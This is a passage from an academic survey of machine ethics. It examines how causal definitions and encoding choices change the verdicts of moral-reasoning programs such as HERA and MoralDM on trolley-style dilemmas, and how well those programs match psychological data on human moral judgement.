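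The default also separates harming people from failing to benefit them. Not tipping waiters harms them in the United States, where they depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage and accept that people will disagree about the right default.

Proponents of a rival definition object that, under the definition by Richens and colleagues, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. By that definition, a doctor who prescribes the standard drug does not harm a patient who has a rare and terrible reaction to it. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

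Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, raise a different problem. They imagine three ways to treat latent tuberculosis and rank the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

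Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment does, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones do. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the treatment that helps at least as many patients as it harms would end up with one that is worse than none. The average result is 3.5 in all three cases, so they tie on expected utility when these ranks are used as utilities.

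This affects the penalty proposed by Richens and colleagues less than it seems to. The circle arises because the doctor counts how many patients lose but ignores how much they lose, and changes the baseline after every switch. If the default is fixed, the penalty gives each option a single score, so the options can be ranked without a circle.

Sawant and Stensrud's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so even a perfect trial only sets limits on how many patients a treatment harms. The two treatments for the deadly disease would produce identical survival figures, so a program could tell them apart only with a causal model that explains why each patient died.

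### Where the definition changes the verdict

The utilitarian and Pareto principles do not depend on what counts as a cause, and neither do rules that only rank outcomes by class.

The doctrine of double effect depends on the definition of causing, because its HERA formula adds up only the consequences that the action directly causes. In the boat case, the total is 3 if the heaviest passenger's death is left out and 2 if it is counted, so the formula permits throwing him overboard either way. If only one other person is aboard, the totals are 1 and 0, and the formula requires more than 0. It therefore permits throwing him overboard under the but-for test, which leaves out his death, but not under the other tests, which count it.

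The definition can also change whether a death counts as a means. Suppose that pushing the man off the bridge also releases an emergency brake farther down the track, but the trolley hits him first and stops:

```
m  := b1                  the man dies if pushed
k  := b1 and not m        the brake stops the trolley if he does not
c2 := not m and not k     the five die if nothing stops it
```

The pushed man's death actually stops the trolley. If the program sets m (his death) to false, the brake stops the trolley instead and the five still live. Under the but-for test, his death is therefore not a means of saving them, and the formula permits the push. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the program can hold k (the brake stopping the trolley) at false, because the brake did not actually stop it. If m is then set to false, the five die, so his death is a means and the formula forbids the push.

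The but-for test is the more permissive test in both examples. This is a serious drawback for a machine that could kill, because the machine could deny causing a death whenever something else would have killed the victim anyway. A defender of the test can reply that the heaviest passenger loses very little by going overboard. That is a good reason to permit the act, but a program can record how much worse off he is as harm without denying that the crew killed him.

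To choose between the tests, it would help to decide what a principle uses the word "cause" for. A rule about who is responsible for a death needs a test that identifies Suzy and both factories, which favours the NESS test or the Halpern–Pearl definition. A rule about whether an action leaves someone worse off needs a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. More facts about the boat would not settle which test is right, because all the tests start from the same facts.

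If the aim is to match ordinary moral judgment, researchers could also ask people about cases where the tests give different results. The standard switch and push cases are no use for this, because each death in them has only one sufficient cause and all the tests give the same result.

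## How choices made in the encoding change the verdict

Two people who agree on what it means to cause a death can still encode the same story differently. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that once a modeller has picked the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and in principle anyone can check them. But picking the variables is partly subjective. Asked what caused a car crash, a traffic engineer might name the bad road design, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. With suitable variables, a causal model can support each answer.

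Because of this freedom, a program in machine ethics may merely repeat a judgment its programmer wrote in. One way to check is to encode the same events differently and apply the published formulas again. Each change below affects only a few lines of an encoding and reverses at least one verdict.

### Scoring survival at zero

In the original switch encoding, each death counts −1 and each survival +1. But the people on the tracks are already alive, so an encoder could reasonably score survival as 0 because it gains them nothing. Kuhnert and colleagues consider this but also find it intuitive that escaping danger has positive value, so they leave the question to experiments. They note that their findings do not depend on the answer.

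Those findings are about totals and dominance. Throwing the switch still has the higher total, but the formula for double effect depends on whether each score is above or below zero:

| Score per person | Total if the bystander acts | Total if the bystander refrains | Switch, double effect | Push, double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death −1, survival +1 | 4 | −4 | permissible | forbidden |
| Death −1, survival 0 | −1 | −5 | forbidden | forbidden |
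| Death 0, survival +1 | 5 | 1 | permissible | permissible |

If survival scores 0, the bystander at the switch intends nothing with a positive score, so the action fails the condition that the agent must intend something good. The direct consequences add up to −1, so it also fails the condition that they be good overall. The condition on means was supposed to separate the push from the switch, but it no longer has any effect, because it forbids bad outcomes that lead to good ones and there are no good outcomes.

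An encoder who counts lives saved might instead score death at 0. Then no outcome is bad, so nothing can be a bad means, and the formula permits the push.

A better formula would compare each outcome with what happens if the bystander does nothing. The death on the side track would then count as a loss and the survival of the five as a gain, wherever the encoder set the zero point. But this requires a default option, and researchers who define harm disagree about defaults.

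Even the finding about dominance depends on whether an outcome that scores exactly zero counts as bad. It does under Kuhnert and colleagues' definition as printed. If survival scores 0, the survival of the three other passengers in the boat then becomes a "bad" outcome of throwing the heaviest one overboard. Refraining does not have this outcome, so throwing him overboard no longer dominates. Lindner and colleagues count only scores below zero as bad, so the finding holds under their definition.

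### Counting heads in the boat

The boat encoding has separate variables for the heaviest passenger and the other three. An encoder could record only how many people die:

```
By person                              By head count

c1 := not a1     the boat sinks        d1 := a1        one person dies
c2 := a1 or c1   the heaviest dies     d4 := not a1    four people die
c3 := c1         the other three die

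c2  -1    not c2  +1                   d1  -1    not d1  +1
c3  -3    not c3  +3                   d4  -4    not d4  +4
```

By head count, throwing him overboard totals 3 and refraining totals −3, so the utilitarian verdict does not change, but the Pareto verdict does. The encoding now counts it as a good outcome of refraining that the number of deaths is not exactly one. Throwing him overboard lacks this outcome, so it no longer dominates refraining, and the Pareto principle permits the crew to let all four drown.

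Kuhnert and colleagues insist that the model include the fact that the heaviest passenger dies either way. They are right that the head count omits a relevant fact, but the program cannot detect the omission.

The verdict also depends on how the variables count deaths. Suppose they are "at least one person dies" and "at least four people die". The first is true under both options and the second is true only if the crew refrains, so throwing him overboard dominates again. The same wording changes the verdict in the switch case, where at least one person dies under both options and at least five die only if the bystander refrains. Throwing the switch now dominates, so the Pareto principle forbids standing by, which it permitted before.

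### The man's body or his death

In the push case, the original equations assume that the man's death stops the trolley. The alternative is that his body stops it:

```
His death stops the trolley         His body stops the trolley

c1 := b1        he dies             h  := b1        the trolley hits him
c2 := not c1    the five die        c1 := h         he dies
                                    c2 := not h     the five die
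```

The program tests whether his death is a means by setting c1 to false and leaving the push in place. In the first version, the five die. In the second, the trolley still hits the man and stops, so the five live and his death is not a means to saving them. The other conditions hold as before, so the formula permits the push. The second version is also more realistic, since a man who survived the collision would still have stopped the trolley.

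This is the closeness problem again, the difficulty of saying when a harm is close enough to the agent's means to count as part of them. *Niebezpieczne związki* (Chyrowicz, 2023) traces the problem to the 1967 paper by Philippa Foot that also introduced the trolley problem. The classic illustration is a group of explorers who cannot leave a cave because a large man is stuck in the entrance. If they blow him up, they could claim that they meant only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. That claim is absurd, but it is hard to say exactly where to draw the line between means and side effects.

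The problem also affects a traditional use of the doctrine. A doctor who opposes abortion even to save the mother's life may still accept removing the womb of a pregnant woman with cancer, though the foetus dies in both cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics see no reason to count the death as part of the means in the first case but a side effect in the second. Philosophers have proposed several solutions, but none has clearly succeeded.

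In HERA, an encoder can block the excuse by giving h, the collision, a negative score. The collision is then a bad outcome without which the five would die, so the formula again forbids the push. The negative score seems reasonable, because being hit by a trolley is bad even for someone who survives it, but the verdict now depends on the encoder's choice to add it.

The event-calculus program by Berreby and colleagues avoids the problem by treating the crash as one event that both stops the train and kills whoever the train hits. The program evaluates each event as a whole, so it cannot separate the useful part of the crash from the fatal part, and it forbids the push.

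With this solution, the program would also forbid pushing a corpse off the bridge to save five people. The printed rules class the crash as undesirable because "not alive" is among its effects, and they do not require the victim to be alive beforehand.

An encoder can also bring the closeness problem back by splitting the crash into an impact that stops the train and a fatal injury that follows. The program would then permit the push, because the event that stops the train is no longer the event that kills someone. To forbid the push again, the encoder would have to add a right not to be injured, which would make the impact itself undesirable.

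### Putting the death into the act

Berreby and colleagues give throwing the switch two effects: the train leaves the main track and enters the side track. If an encoder adds a third effect, that the person on the side track is no longer alive, the rule about ending a life applies to throwing the switch itself. The act is then undesirable and fails the condition that it be good or indifferent in itself.

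Throwing the switch also fails the condition on means. The program counts every event as a consequence of itself, so throwing the switch becomes an undesirable event that prevents the crash with the five people. The program now forbids it, although the same person dies in the same way.

Sarmiento and colleagues report that two earlier projects, including the one by Bonnemains and colleagues, attached the deaths directly to the actions. This made the act itself bad, which Sarmiento and colleagues call "a product of the formalisation".

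In HERA, an encoder could delete c1 and give throwing the switch itself a score of −1. The formula for double effect then forbids the act, while the utilitarian formula does not count the death because it leaves out scores on acts. If five people were on the side track and one on the main track, and the encoder gave throwing the switch a score of −5, the utilitarian formula would count only the person on the main track. Throwing the switch would total 1 and refraining −1, so the formula would require the bystander to kill five people to save one.

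Sarmiento and colleagues recommend encoding the act so that it moves only the trolley. This prevents both mistakes, but it is hard to apply consistently. They contrast throwing a switch with shooting someone, yet pulling a trigger only sets a bullet in motion. If an act's built-in effects must stop at the first physical movement, shooting someone is also morally indifferent in itself. If they may include the death, whoever writes the encoding has to justify including it for shooting but not for throwing the switch.

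### Intention written in by hand

Changing a label is even easier than changing an equation. In the 2007 programs by Pereira and Saptawijaya, the code `i_kill` marks an intentional killing and `ni_kill` an unintentional one. Slightly simplified, the rules are:

```
Switch       the ending is ni_kill(N)   if the train changes track

and N people die

Push         the ending is i_kill(N)    if a human stops the train

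and N people die

Constraint   reject every scenario whose ending is i_kill(N)
```

Changing one letter in a rule can change what the program does, even when the facts about the train and the people stay the same. If someone deletes the "n" from the switch rule, the program does not throw the switch. If someone adds an "n" to the push rule, the program pushes the man off the bridge, because it ranks one death as better than five.

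Berreby and colleagues object that the rules supply the intention. They also warn that writing a separate program for each case can lead to inconsistent labels. The programs can't support a discussion of responsibility either, because they don't represent how an action leads to its consequences.

The 2007 paper gives another example of an answer written in by hand. In one variation, either a man or a rock is within reach on the bridge, but not both. For this case, Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced the general preference for fewer deaths with a rule that discards any scenario in which people die while a rock is within reach. The program then shoves the rock and leaves the man alone, as most people would want, but the new rule already mentions the rock. Matching people's answers is therefore weak evidence that the program reasons as they do. The paper presents the work as preliminary, with the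 stated aim of building a toolkit for expressing whatever moral rules a user chooses.

### Can the facts be free of ethics?

Berreby and colleagues call their description of the train and the tracks an "entirely ethics-free model of the world". It improves on the 2007 programs because the verdicts on the switch and the push follow from it without any labels.

But the description still contains moral choices. Treating the crash as one event settles the closeness problem before any moral rule applies. Berreby and colleagues say they put people into numbered groups because the doctrine's proportionality condition has to compare numbers. This grouping can change a verdict because the program never adds the groups up. It forbids killing five people to save one if the encoder lists the five as a single group, but permits it if the encoder lists them as five groups of one.

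*Causes and Explanations*, which set out the Halpern–Pearl definition, accepts that the choice of causal model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on what the model is for. A model built to apply double effect will contain the distinctions it needs.

Moral norms can influence what counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that equations alone are not enough, because cases with matching equations sometimes call for different answers, so they add information about what is normal. If someone leaves work at the usual time and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic, people blame the traffic, not the time of departure. But "normal" can refer to moral obligations as well as to statistics. If an encoder marks an act as abnormal because it is wrong, and the program then condemns the act because it caused a death, the argument is circular.

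So the separation keeps the programmer's judgment but changes what it controls. The label `i_kill` settles the verdict on one case, while a rule that a crash ends the life of whoever it hits applies to every crash, including those the programmer never considered. The rule can give a wrong answer in such a case, as it does with the corpse. Whether a program can reach conclusions its programmer did not put there is a reasonable test of whether it reasons, since a program that only repeats stored answers cannot do so.

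### Exposing and testing the choices

Defenders of explicit encodings can accept all of this and reply that the choices are at least open to inspection. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) concedes that its formalism cannot settle which causal model is right, but says the formalism lets people describe carefully how models differ. For example, two people who disagree about the push can discover that one thinks the man's death stops the trolley and the other thinks his body does. They can then argue about whether that difference should matter.

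This is a strong reply, but it depends on someone inspecting the encoding. A reader could easily miss the symbol that makes a score of zero count as bad, or not see how a choice such as k in MoralDM affects the verdict. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse, and that a story often does not specify which variables to use.

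Shared conventions remove some of the modeler's freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock recommend that no two variables in a model be logically related. For example, a model should not have separate variables for "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly", because she cannot say hello loudly without saying hello. This rules out both ways of counting deaths in the boat case. Exactly one death and exactly four deaths cannot occur together, and if at least four people die, at least one does.

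Their other advice, that a model should be able to represent the relevant possibilities, is less helpful to followers of double effect. The trolley might hit the man without killing him, so the encoder needs separate variables for the collision and the death, and that version permits the push. A convention that makes sense for finding causes can thus favour one moral verdict over another. The guidelines also leave open how to score survival.

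A second safeguard is to have the story encoded by people who don't know the rule or the expected verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people's moral beliefs affected their judgments about causes, so an encoder who knows which verdict to expect may lean towards it. Pereira and Saptawijaya, Berreby and colleagues, and Lindner and colleagues all encoded their own test cases for rules they had already chosen. Independent encoders would have less opportunity to fit the encoding to the rule or the verdict. If two of them wrote different equations, the differences would show where the story leaves room for judgment.

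However, encoders with similar training may make the same questionable choice without noticing. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) notes that causal models raise questions about their builders' bias, and even about who is allowed to build them. An adversarial check may work better. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a lawyer who must defend a causal model in court while the opposing lawyer looks for legitimate ways to attack it.

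A third safeguard is to test whether a verdict stays the same when the case is re-encoded. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding variables to a model one at a time. If the answer keeps changing, nobody should rely on one version, but if it stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept it. In the push case, adding a variable for the collision changes the answer from "his death is a means" to "his death is not a means". Adding more variables between the collision and either the man's death or the survival of the five does not change it back. By this test, the usual verdict that his death is a means is unstable, unless the encoder also scores the collision as bad.

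HERA can already report such disagreements. Lindner and colleagues let a robot assign probabilities to several models, though so far they have varied only the values of outcomes and have left causal knowledge and intentions for later work. Suppose the robot gave equal probability to the two versions of the push, with no score on the collision. Its belief that the push is permissible would be 0.5 under double effect, which would be a good reason to ask a human, and 1 under the utilitarian principle. The 1 would not mean that the push is right, since a rule that permitted everything would also produce it. The utilitarian principle gives the same verdict on both versions only because it ignores how the man's death comes about.

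## How well the encodings match people's judgements

Most people can reject a program's verdict even when every reasonable encoding of the case produces it. Several developers have therefore compared their programs' verdicts with answers that psychologists had collected. The programs treat some of the psychology as more settled than it is.

### The findings the programs imitate

MoralDM relies mainly on the idea that people with protected values resist doing harm, even to prevent greater harm. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) reports three experiments in which such people had an especially large omission bias, a preference for harm caused by omissions over equal or smaller harm caused by acts. In two of the experiments, people with protected values also cared less about how many acts were involved, but Ritov and Baron call this tendency weak. MoralDM's rule that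 a protected value makes the program less sensitive to the number of lives therefore has less support than its preference for doing nothing.

Later studies disagree about how general omission bias is. *Protected Values* used environmental scenarios and found the opposite, that people with protected values preferred to act because they felt obliged to. Baron and Ritov reviewed such challenges and reported new data in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*. *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* replicated the original correlation and argues that protected values against omissions are rare, because they could create endless obligations to act. *The Omission Strategy* (2011) calls the effect highly replicable in the laboratory and gives a real-world example: many Hindus in India refuse to kill cows but will let them starve. The bias seems real, but a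 program that always prefers inaction when a protected value is at stake will misrepresent someone who feels obliged to save a forest.

*Throwing a Bomb on a Person* (Waldmann and Dieterich, 2007) provides the second set of data, answers from 56 students in Göttingen to dilemmas about a bomb, a train, a virus and a torpedo. Each student read only one of two versions of each dilemma, one in which the intervention redirects the threat and one in which it moves or uses the victims. For example, in one version someone can destroy a torpedo in a way that sinks a submarine with three soldiers aboard, and in the other they can order three soldiers to steer their boat into the torpedo's path. The students rated whether to act from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). In all four dilemmas they leaned towards acting when the action redirected the threat and against it when the action targeted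 the victims. The difference was large, at 1.71 standard deviations.

Waldmann and Dieterich explain this by what people focus on. People considering whether to redirect a trolley compare its two paths, and so compare five deaths with one. When the option is to move a person, they compare that person's death with that person's survival and think less about the five, an effect Waldmann and Dieterich call "intervention myopia".

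### Eight out of eight

Dehghani and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority of participants in the original study. These are the results from their papers and from Dehghani's dissertation:

| Test | Rules alone | Analogy alone | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight scenarios, four from each psychology study | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| All twelve scenarios from Ritov and Baron | 8 | 11 | 11 |
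| Four pairs from Waldmann and Dieterich | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The first result is well above chance, since flipping a coin for each answer would get all eight right only once in 256 attempts. However, chance is the wrong baseline for Ritov and Baron's scenarios, because the accepted answer was always "do nothing". A program that always gave that answer would have scored twelve out of twelve on them, beating MoralDM.

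The developers also knew the target data when they wrote the rules. The protected values in the knowledge base cover exactly the subjects of the four scenarios from Ritov and Baron in the first test: a famine, endangered fish, an old forest and a factory. The second test has twelve scenarios, including these four. If the rules solved those four again, they solved only four of the eight new scenarios.

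To guard against fitting the encoding to the answer, Dehghani and colleagues used translation software that also served other projects. But the software could not handle eight of the twelve scenarios, so they encoded those by hand.

Dehghani and colleagues describe the third test as a choice between two versions of a dilemma, such as throwing the bomb or throwing a guest onto it, but Waldmann and Dieterich's students never faced that choice. Pilot research had shown that people who see both versions carry their judgment over from one to the other, which removes the difference. So MoralDM reproduced a preference in a setting where people might not show it. It also got all four pairs right, even though Dehghani and colleagues' paper describes the effect of causal structure backwards. Either the running program differs from its description, or the test did not depend on that part of the program.

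Dehghani and colleagues tested whether the analogy module learns from experience by building every possible library of one to seven cases from the eight solved scenarios, 254 in all, and running the module with each library on the scenarios left out. The share of correct answers rose steadily with library size (r = .97), and the share of scenarios left unanswered fell (r = −.95). Wrong answers stayed between 18% and 25%, so extra precedents made the module answer more often without reducing its share of errors. The correlations are less informative than they look, because each compares only seven averages, one per library size, and all the libraries draw on the same eight scenarios.

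### A perfect score that allows no errors

Blass and Forbus used four pairs of dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich. They tested each dilemma with every combination of the other seven as precedents, giving 127 libraries of precedents per dilemma and 1,016 tests in total. In a library of all seven, three precedents have the same structure as the new dilemma and four are misleading.

With seven precedents, the program was right every time, whether it searched generalisations or compared the new dilemma with every stored case. The fast search through separate cases did worse than the other two methods once the library held five or more precedents, and had to search again in 35% of tests, compared with 25% for generalisations. Because the consistency check rules out wrong answers, these results measure how often the program found a usable precedent, not how often it would mislead someone.

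Blass and Forbus report that, on "the same eight test cases", their method outperformed the older analogy module, which was right at most 75% of the time. But according to the dissertation, four of the older module's eight cases came from Ritov and Baron, so some of the improvement may come from the change of cases.

The human judgements used to check the programs are themselves uncertain. Waldmann and Dieterich reported average ratings, not how many students favoured each option. When they gave the train dilemma to new students, the version in which acting moves the victims averaged 3.73, just above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Students in the first experiment had leaned against acting in the same version. The new students read only one story, with a diagram, which may explain the change. But a program that matched the first group's judgement could fail to match the second's.

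### The looped track

The second experiment, with 123 students, is the most useful test here because it separates two explanations that the standard cases do not. A train is about to hit a bus with ten passengers, and each way of saving them seriously harms two people in another bus. In a new version, the side track loops back to the main track, so the train would still reach the ten if the other bus did not stop it. Harming the two people in the other bus is then a means to saving the ten, although the action only redirects the train.

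| Version | Are the two a means? | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the train onto an ordinary side track | no | 4.85 |
| Redirect the train onto a looped track | yes | 4.74 |
| Push the bus with two passengers into the train's path | yes | 3.73 |

The first two ratings do not differ significantly, but both differ from the third. The ratings depended on whether the action targeted the train or the victims.

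This is a problem for programs based on double effect. If t stands for harm to the two and n for harm to the ten, the looped track has these equations:

```
t := a1          the two are harmed if the train is redirected
n := not t       the ten are harmed unless the two are
```

The equations for redirecting the train into a man whose body stops it have the same form as those for pushing the man off the bridge. The HERA formula therefore forbids the redirection, although the students favoured it almost as strongly as redirecting the train onto an ordinary side track. An encoder could add a variable for the collision and say that the collision, rather than the harm, stops the train. The formula would then permit the redirection, but it would also permit the push. No consistent encoding of the two cases lets the formula accept one and reject the other. The program by Blass and Forbus would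 have similar trouble, because its facts record whether the harm is a means but not whether the action moves the threat or the victim.

Other evidence suggests that it still matters to some extent whether harm is a means to the good outcome. Waldmann and Dieterich mention a study by Marc Hauser, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman in which answers to the looped-track version fell between those to the other two. Waldmann and Dieterich attribute this to the study's wording, which introduced the victim as a heavy object that would slow the trolley. *Moral judgment reloaded* (2014) found that people accepted harm more readily when it was a side effect rather than a means, when it was less personal, when their own life was at stake, or when the victim would have died anyway. A program that matched all these tendencies would need to encode who benefits and how the harm happens, as well as whether the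 harm lies on the path to the good outcome.

### Iranian and American answers

The dissertation's data from Iran show that how well a program matches people's judgements depends heavily on whose judgements are used. Dehghani gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 people. Most of those who treated life as a protected value chose to redirect the famine convoy, and 81% of those with a protected value about fish also chose to act. But in the forest and factory dilemmas, 89% and 85% of those with a protected value preferred to do nothing.

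Dehghani then added a rule that permits sacrificing a smaller group for a larger one where the culture considers this moral. With this rule, MoralDM matched all four results, but Dehghani wrote the rule to explain these answers, so the match is not an independent test of it. The results also cover only people with protected values. In the forest dilemma, only 29% of participants had a protected value, and 89% of those refused to act, which is about a quarter of everyone asked.

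A more ambitious study used stories that most Iranians know. In one, the wrestler Pourya Vali loses on purpose. In another, a boy dies destroying an enemy tank, and in a third, a farmer risks his life to stop a train before it hits a landslide. Dehghani wrote versions that changed the surface details, the structure, both of these, or the sacred value at stake, and asked 364 Iranians and 48 American students what the main character should do. The table shows the percentage of Iranians who chose sacrifice, with MoralDM's choice in the last row.

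| Story | New details | New structure | Both | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler | 83 | 65 | 82 | 68 |
| Boy and tank | 50 | 32 | 45 | 30 |
| Farmer and train | 83 | 56 | 47 | – |
| *MoralDM* | *sacrifice* | *self-interest* | *self-interest* | *self-interest* |

Iranians chose sacrifice more often when only a story's details had changed than when only its structure had, as the theory of analogy predicts. The Americans, who did not know the stories, showed no significant differences between versions. Dehghani concludes that MoralDM matched the Iranian results. It matched their general direction, but under the majority standard from the earlier tests it gave the wrong answer in four of the eleven cases, and one was a tie. MoralDM's choices reversed completely between versions, while the Iranians' choices differed only moderately. For example, most Iranians still wanted the wrestler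 to lose when the prize would only buy his opponent's mother expensive clothes.

### Which dilemma is harder?

Besides comparing verdicts, researchers can test whether an encoding predicts which decisions people find difficult. Kuhnert and colleagues used their models to make such predictions. The utilitarian and Pareto principles give different verdicts in the switch case but the same verdict in the boat case, so the researchers expected people to find the boat case easier. They also included a pregnancy case, in which doctors can save either a woman or her unborn triplets. This case has the same equations as the switch case, so they expected the two to be equally hard.

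Sixty people recruited online compared the three dilemmas in pairs. For each pair, they picked the harder decision, assuming they wanted to save lives, and then moved a slider from 0 (hardly) to 100 (extremely) to show how much harder it was. The last column combines the averages that Kuhnert and colleagues give for the two groups in each pair.

| Pair | Picked as harder | Average slider rating |
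|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy or switch | 30 to 30 | 66 |
| Pregnancy or boat | 38 to 22 | 56 |
| Switch or boat | 44 to 16 | 48 |

The choices fit the prediction, though the second result is weaker than the paper reports. Kuhnert and colleagues describe it as significant at the 5% level, but the exact two-sided test they name gives a p-value of 5.2%. The third result is much stronger.

The slider ratings match the encodings less well. Within each pair, Kuhnert and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings of people who had picked one dilemma and those who had picked the other, which they treat as confirmation. But the ratings were highest for the pregnancy and switch cases, the pair that was supposed to be equally difficult. The 30 to 30 split may mean that people strongly disagreed about which was harder. They did not test the differences between pairs, so chance or the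 order of the questions could also explain the higher ratings.

The boat was the only dilemma in the study in which one option dominates the other. Kuhnert and colleagues modelled a second such dilemma, about shooting down a hijacked plane, but did not test it. Something else about the boat could therefore have made it seem easier, and the researchers ask for a larger replication with better balanced materials. Their explanation has some indirect support from the finding that people more readily harm someone who would die anyway, although that finding is about how willing people are to act, not how difficult they find the choice.

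### Larger tests and language models

Eight or twelve scenarios are too few to distinguish a good rule from one that happens to fit. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) describes a way to produce many more. The method starts with a causal graph and varies three features: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable, and whether it results from an act or an omission. This gives eight versions of each story. A language model fills in the details, people check the first stage of its output, and both people and language models judge the stories. Developers of symbolic programs could use the same stories. Because the graph exists before anyone judges the story, an encoder has less opportunity to fit the graph to the expected verdict.

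Language models also make the standard cases a weaker test, because they show that a program can match the familiar pattern of judgements without anyone writing a causal graph for it. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models largely reproduced the human contrast between the switch and the push, with some departures. It suggests that they learned how people describe the importance of personal force, since they have no physical aversion to pushing anyone. Models may also respond differently to famous cases. According to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT had learned to recognise the trolley dilemma and no longer recommended either option.

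Language models do not always match people, though. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites work by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, who found that the models amplify human biases in moral decisions. *OMIT the Action* (2026) looks for a measure of omission bias that does not change with how the question is framed. A useful next study would give a language model, a causal model and people the same unfamiliar dilemmas. Even if both models matched people equally well, the causal model would have the advantage that a reader can find the line that caused a mistake.

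### Should a moral machine agree with people?

Blass and Forbus think that machines must learn and reason about morality as people do if we are to trust them with decisions such as those made while driving. Dehghani considers comparison with human data essential for building agents that can reason morally. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for artificial agents, takes a similar view and recommends combining quick intuition with slower deliberation, as psychologists believe people do.

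Matching people's judgements may not mean that a program judges well. Ritov and Baron call the preference for harmful omissions a bias, and Waldmann and Dieterich call the neglect of background victims myopia. If these are errors, MoralDM scores high by reliably reproducing them. A utilitarian program would score zero on Ritov and Baron's twelve scenarios, even though on this view all its answers would be right.

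Deontologists can answer that using the word "bias" assumes that only outcomes matter. Someone who refuses to divert the convoy may have a good reason not to cause a hundred deaths. The data show only what people choose, so they cannot settle whether those choices are right.

Experiments can still help to identify judgments that people would stand by. In Waldmann and Dieterich's pilot research, people's judgments of moving the threat and moving the victim no longer differed once they saw both versions. That is a reason not to build the distinction into a machine, though some participants may only have wanted to look consistent. A judgment that people keep after comparing the versions and hearing the objections is a better target for an encoding than their first reaction to one story.

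The right standard also depends on the program's purpose. Dehghani set out to model how ordinary people reason, and such a model should reproduce their mistakes. A care robot has to be predictable to the people around it, but it could achieve this by following a simple rule they know in advance, even if they would sometimes have chosen differently.

Treating the majority's judgement as correct also hides how divided people are. Only a narrow majority of the website visitors whom Awad and colleagues surveyed favoured the push. A robot that copied the majority would push the man, against the judgement of almost half the respondents.

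## Where the graphs come from and what it costs to reason over them

All the programs so far started with a dilemma that somebody had already reduced to a few lines. The switch case fits into two equations because the story lists the options, the people at risk and what will happen to them. A care robot or a self-driving car isn't given such a list, so a person or a program has to write its encodings, and the machine then has to reason over graphs with many more outcomes than the two deaths in the switch case.

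### Writing a model or learning one

The researchers usually write the model themselves. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends principles like HERA's from single acts to whole plans. Its switch case has four variables: the state of the one man, the state of the five, the position of the trolley and the position of the lever. The trolley advances by itself at times 1 and 2. Whoever encodes the case also has to supply ten scores, six of which are zero.

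In their push case, the man is either "on the bridge" or "dead on the track". The model has no state for a man who is alive on the track, so it cannot represent whether his body or his death stops the trolley. They also score pushing itself at −1 and throwing the switch at 0, so the rule against acts that are bad in themselves separates the two cases only because of the scores they assigned.

People may also be tempted to adjust models they build by hand. In TPTP's self-driving car exercise, students revise their moral axioms and try again whenever the theorem prover's answer surprises them. This is a good way to find mistakes, but a student who stops once the answers are no longer surprising has fitted the axioms to the expected answers. The people in the scenarios differ in seven respects, such as age and health, so even with two values for each, the axioms would have to cover 128 kinds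 of person.

Hammond and Belle doubt that examples designed by experts will work for systems with hundreds or thousands of variables, and propose learning the model from records of past decisions. Every record has to cover the same variables, including any background factors that directly caused the decision. They can also learn the utilities, by assuming that how often people choose an option is proportional to its expected utility. In the website survey described earlier, 81% chose to throw the switch, so throwing it would be worth 81/19, or about 4.3 times as much as refraining. Only 51% favoured the push, so the program would treat pushing and refraining as almost equal in value, when the survey shows only that people disagreed about which was better.

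Hammond and Belle acknowledge that learning probabilities does not in general reveal causes. It is easier to estimate a graph's probabilities from data than to work out which variables cause which.

### Translating simplified English in 2008

The developers of MoralDM wanted software to write the encodings. Dehghani and colleagues objected that coding by hand is slow, takes expertise and lets researchers tailor an encoding to get the result they want. Fully automatic translation was out of reach in 2008, so a person and a program shared the work:

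1. The experimenter rewrites the dilemma in simplified English.
2. The program parses each sentence and offers its possible readings.
3. The experimenter selects the right ones.
4. The program joins the sentences together, for example by working out whom "them" refers to.
5. The program infers what the choice is and what follows from each option.

The program received the famine convoy case as four short sentences. One states that 1,000 people in a second camp will die, and the next that "you" can save them by ordering the convoy there. The program inferred from these that the choice was between giving the order and doing nothing.

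Moral decisions entered at two points. The original story says that 100 people in the first camp will die "as a result" of redirecting the convoy, whereas the simplified version says that the order will cause them to die. Neither version says that doing nothing causes any deaths, but the program's output links inaction to the 1,000 deaths with the same causal relation it uses for the order. The software's translation therefore settled a question about doing and allowing harm that the story had left open. In HERA's model of the switch case, by contrast, refraining cannot cause anything.

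Nor did the software remove the need for coding by hand, as the tests of MoralDM showed.

### Shared vocabularies

Another way to limit the encoder's freedom is to agree on the terms in advance. In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them, so that different people can describe different cases in the same terms.

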